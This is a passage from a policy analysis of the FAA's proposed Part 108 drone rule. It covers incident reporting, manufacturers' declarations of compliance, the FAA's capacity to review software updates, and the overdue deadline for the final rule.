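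Reports would also need to arrive quickly. If companies reported monthly, six drones on average would fall before the FAA received a full month's data. Operators should report a loss of control within a day, and the FAA should pass the report to every other operator of the same model.

The list of reportable events is good. It includes unplanned and precautionary landings, loss of control or communication, malfunctions that take a drone outside its authorised area, and property damage of more than $500. None of Amazon's eight known collisions and unplanned landings between October 2025 and November 2026 was legally an accident, but all would probably have been reportable, as would Zipline's two parachute landings and Wing's crash in Kemah. Operators would also report each drone's flight hours, make, model and registration number. The FAA could then calculate a failure rate for each model,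 which nobody can do from the companies' public figures.

The FAA would still miss some warnings. The dust that interfered with Amazon's altitude sensor near Phoenix did not bring down a drone, so under this list it might have appeared only in Amazon's records. The fact sheet doesn't list the software version among the flight data, so the FAA would have to match registration numbers with the manufacturer's records to find out whether failures had begun with an update. Adding a column for the software version to the report would make this unnecessary.

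It is also unclear how much of the data the public would see. Failure rates by model would be as useful to customers choosing between manufacturers as to residents.

### The argument for common rules

Supporters of the proposal mostly begin by criticizing the present system. *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025), from the business aviation association NBAA, says operators rely on a "web of waivers and exemptions". AUVSI makes the same complaint and argues that the patchwork has held back growth and innovation. In the FAA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Proposed Rule* (2025), Duffy gave medicine deliveries and crop surveys as examples of what the proposal would allow.

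Common rules could improve safety, though growth isn't evidence of it, because engineers who find a weakness in a shared test can fix it for every manufacturer at once.

The new process would also save the FAA time. According to FLYING, it would let the agency standardise approvals instead of examining operators one by one. Staff could then spend less time reading descriptions of similar drones and more time studying failure reports, which are better evidence of how drones behave than most applications. The reports will be read only if the FAA moves those staff to that work instead of cutting their posts.

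### Can the FAA rely on declarations?

Opponents have focused on the danger to other aircraft. The National Agricultural Aviation Association argues in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". AVweb reports in *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* that right of way dominated the public comments. The use of declarations has received much less scrutiny, though it matters more to people on the ground.

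Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than dishonest manufacturers. A company that hides a known fault risks its business, and inspectors may find the evidence in its files. Honest mistakes are harder to catch. Amazon's engineers presumably believed that their landing detection worked when they flew the December update, and would have signed a declaration in good faith. A second reader could catch errors that the engineers missed.

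The comparison with light-sport aircraft is therefore less reassuring than AUVSI suggests. Unlike a light-sport aeroplane, a delivery drone has no pilot on board who has chosen to accept the risk and can look out of the window when the altimeter is wrong. One update can also reach every drone in a fleet overnight.

Pilot Institute describes Part 108 as part of a strategy to shift responsibility for compliance from the FAA to operators. This shift makes sense where operators know more than the FAA, as they do about their own maintenance or local building sites. The argument is weaker for operators that buy their drones, because a small delivery company can't check the manufacturer's altitude software any better than the FAA can.

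Missing standards are another difficulty. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) advised manufacturers to prepare their designs, production and documents for standards that the FAA accepts. But when GAO reviewed the FAA's plans, there were still none for testing detect-and-avoid systems. If a standard is missing when the rule takes effect, manufacturers will have nothing to declare compliance with, and the FAA will be under pressure to accept an early draft. Manufacturers also help write these standards. Their knowledge is necessary, but they benefit from tests that their current drones can pass.

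The FAA's limited inspection capacity is a real concern, but the workload may be manageable if the agency picks the right changes to inspect. Suppose 20 accepted designs each get one software update a month, and three in ten of these updates could affect whether the drone stays in the air. The FAA would then have 72 critical updates to review a year. If each took an engineer three weeks, the agency would need about five engineers. This safeguard would cost very little for an industry that hopes to make hundreds of millions of deliveries a year.

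With 200 designs, the FAA would need nearly 50, and might prefer to review a random tenth of the updates instead. A manufacturer releasing four critical updates a year would have a 34% chance of at least one review in a given year. Random checks would encourage manufacturers to keep good records, but most harmful updates would be released without review. The FAA would do better to review every change to a short list of functions, beginning with motor shutdown, and leave other changes to the manufacturer.

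### When the final rule is due

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to publish a proposal and another 16 months to issue a final rule. The proposal was due in September 2024, but the FAA published it almost 11 months late, on 7 August 2025. The final rule is due 16 months after publication, so its deadline is now 7 December 2026.

President Trump had set an earlier target in Executive Order 14307, signed on 6 June 2025, which called for a final rule within 240 days, or by 1 February 2026. The FAA missed both that date and 2 April, the deadline DLA Piper calculates by counting the 240 days from the proposal instead.

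Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) reports that the FAA cited the deadline in the President's order when it refused to extend the original comment period, which closed on 6 October 2025. That deadline passed during the reopened comment period, which ran until 11 February 2026.

The FAA's Federal Register record shows 1,025,014 comments on the proposal, while other accounts give about 3,100. The lower figure is more plausible as a count of separate submissions, because a memorandum on the FAA's listening sessions is numbered only 3,130 in the same docket.

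On 10 July 2026, the final rule went to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations. Ryan reported that it was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline. If the deadline were missed, the proposal would not take effect, and delivery companies would keep flying under their exemptions.

Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the rule a starting point for commercial scale. That is accurate for manufacturers in particular, because they cannot declare a drone compliant until the FAA accepts a standard for testing it.
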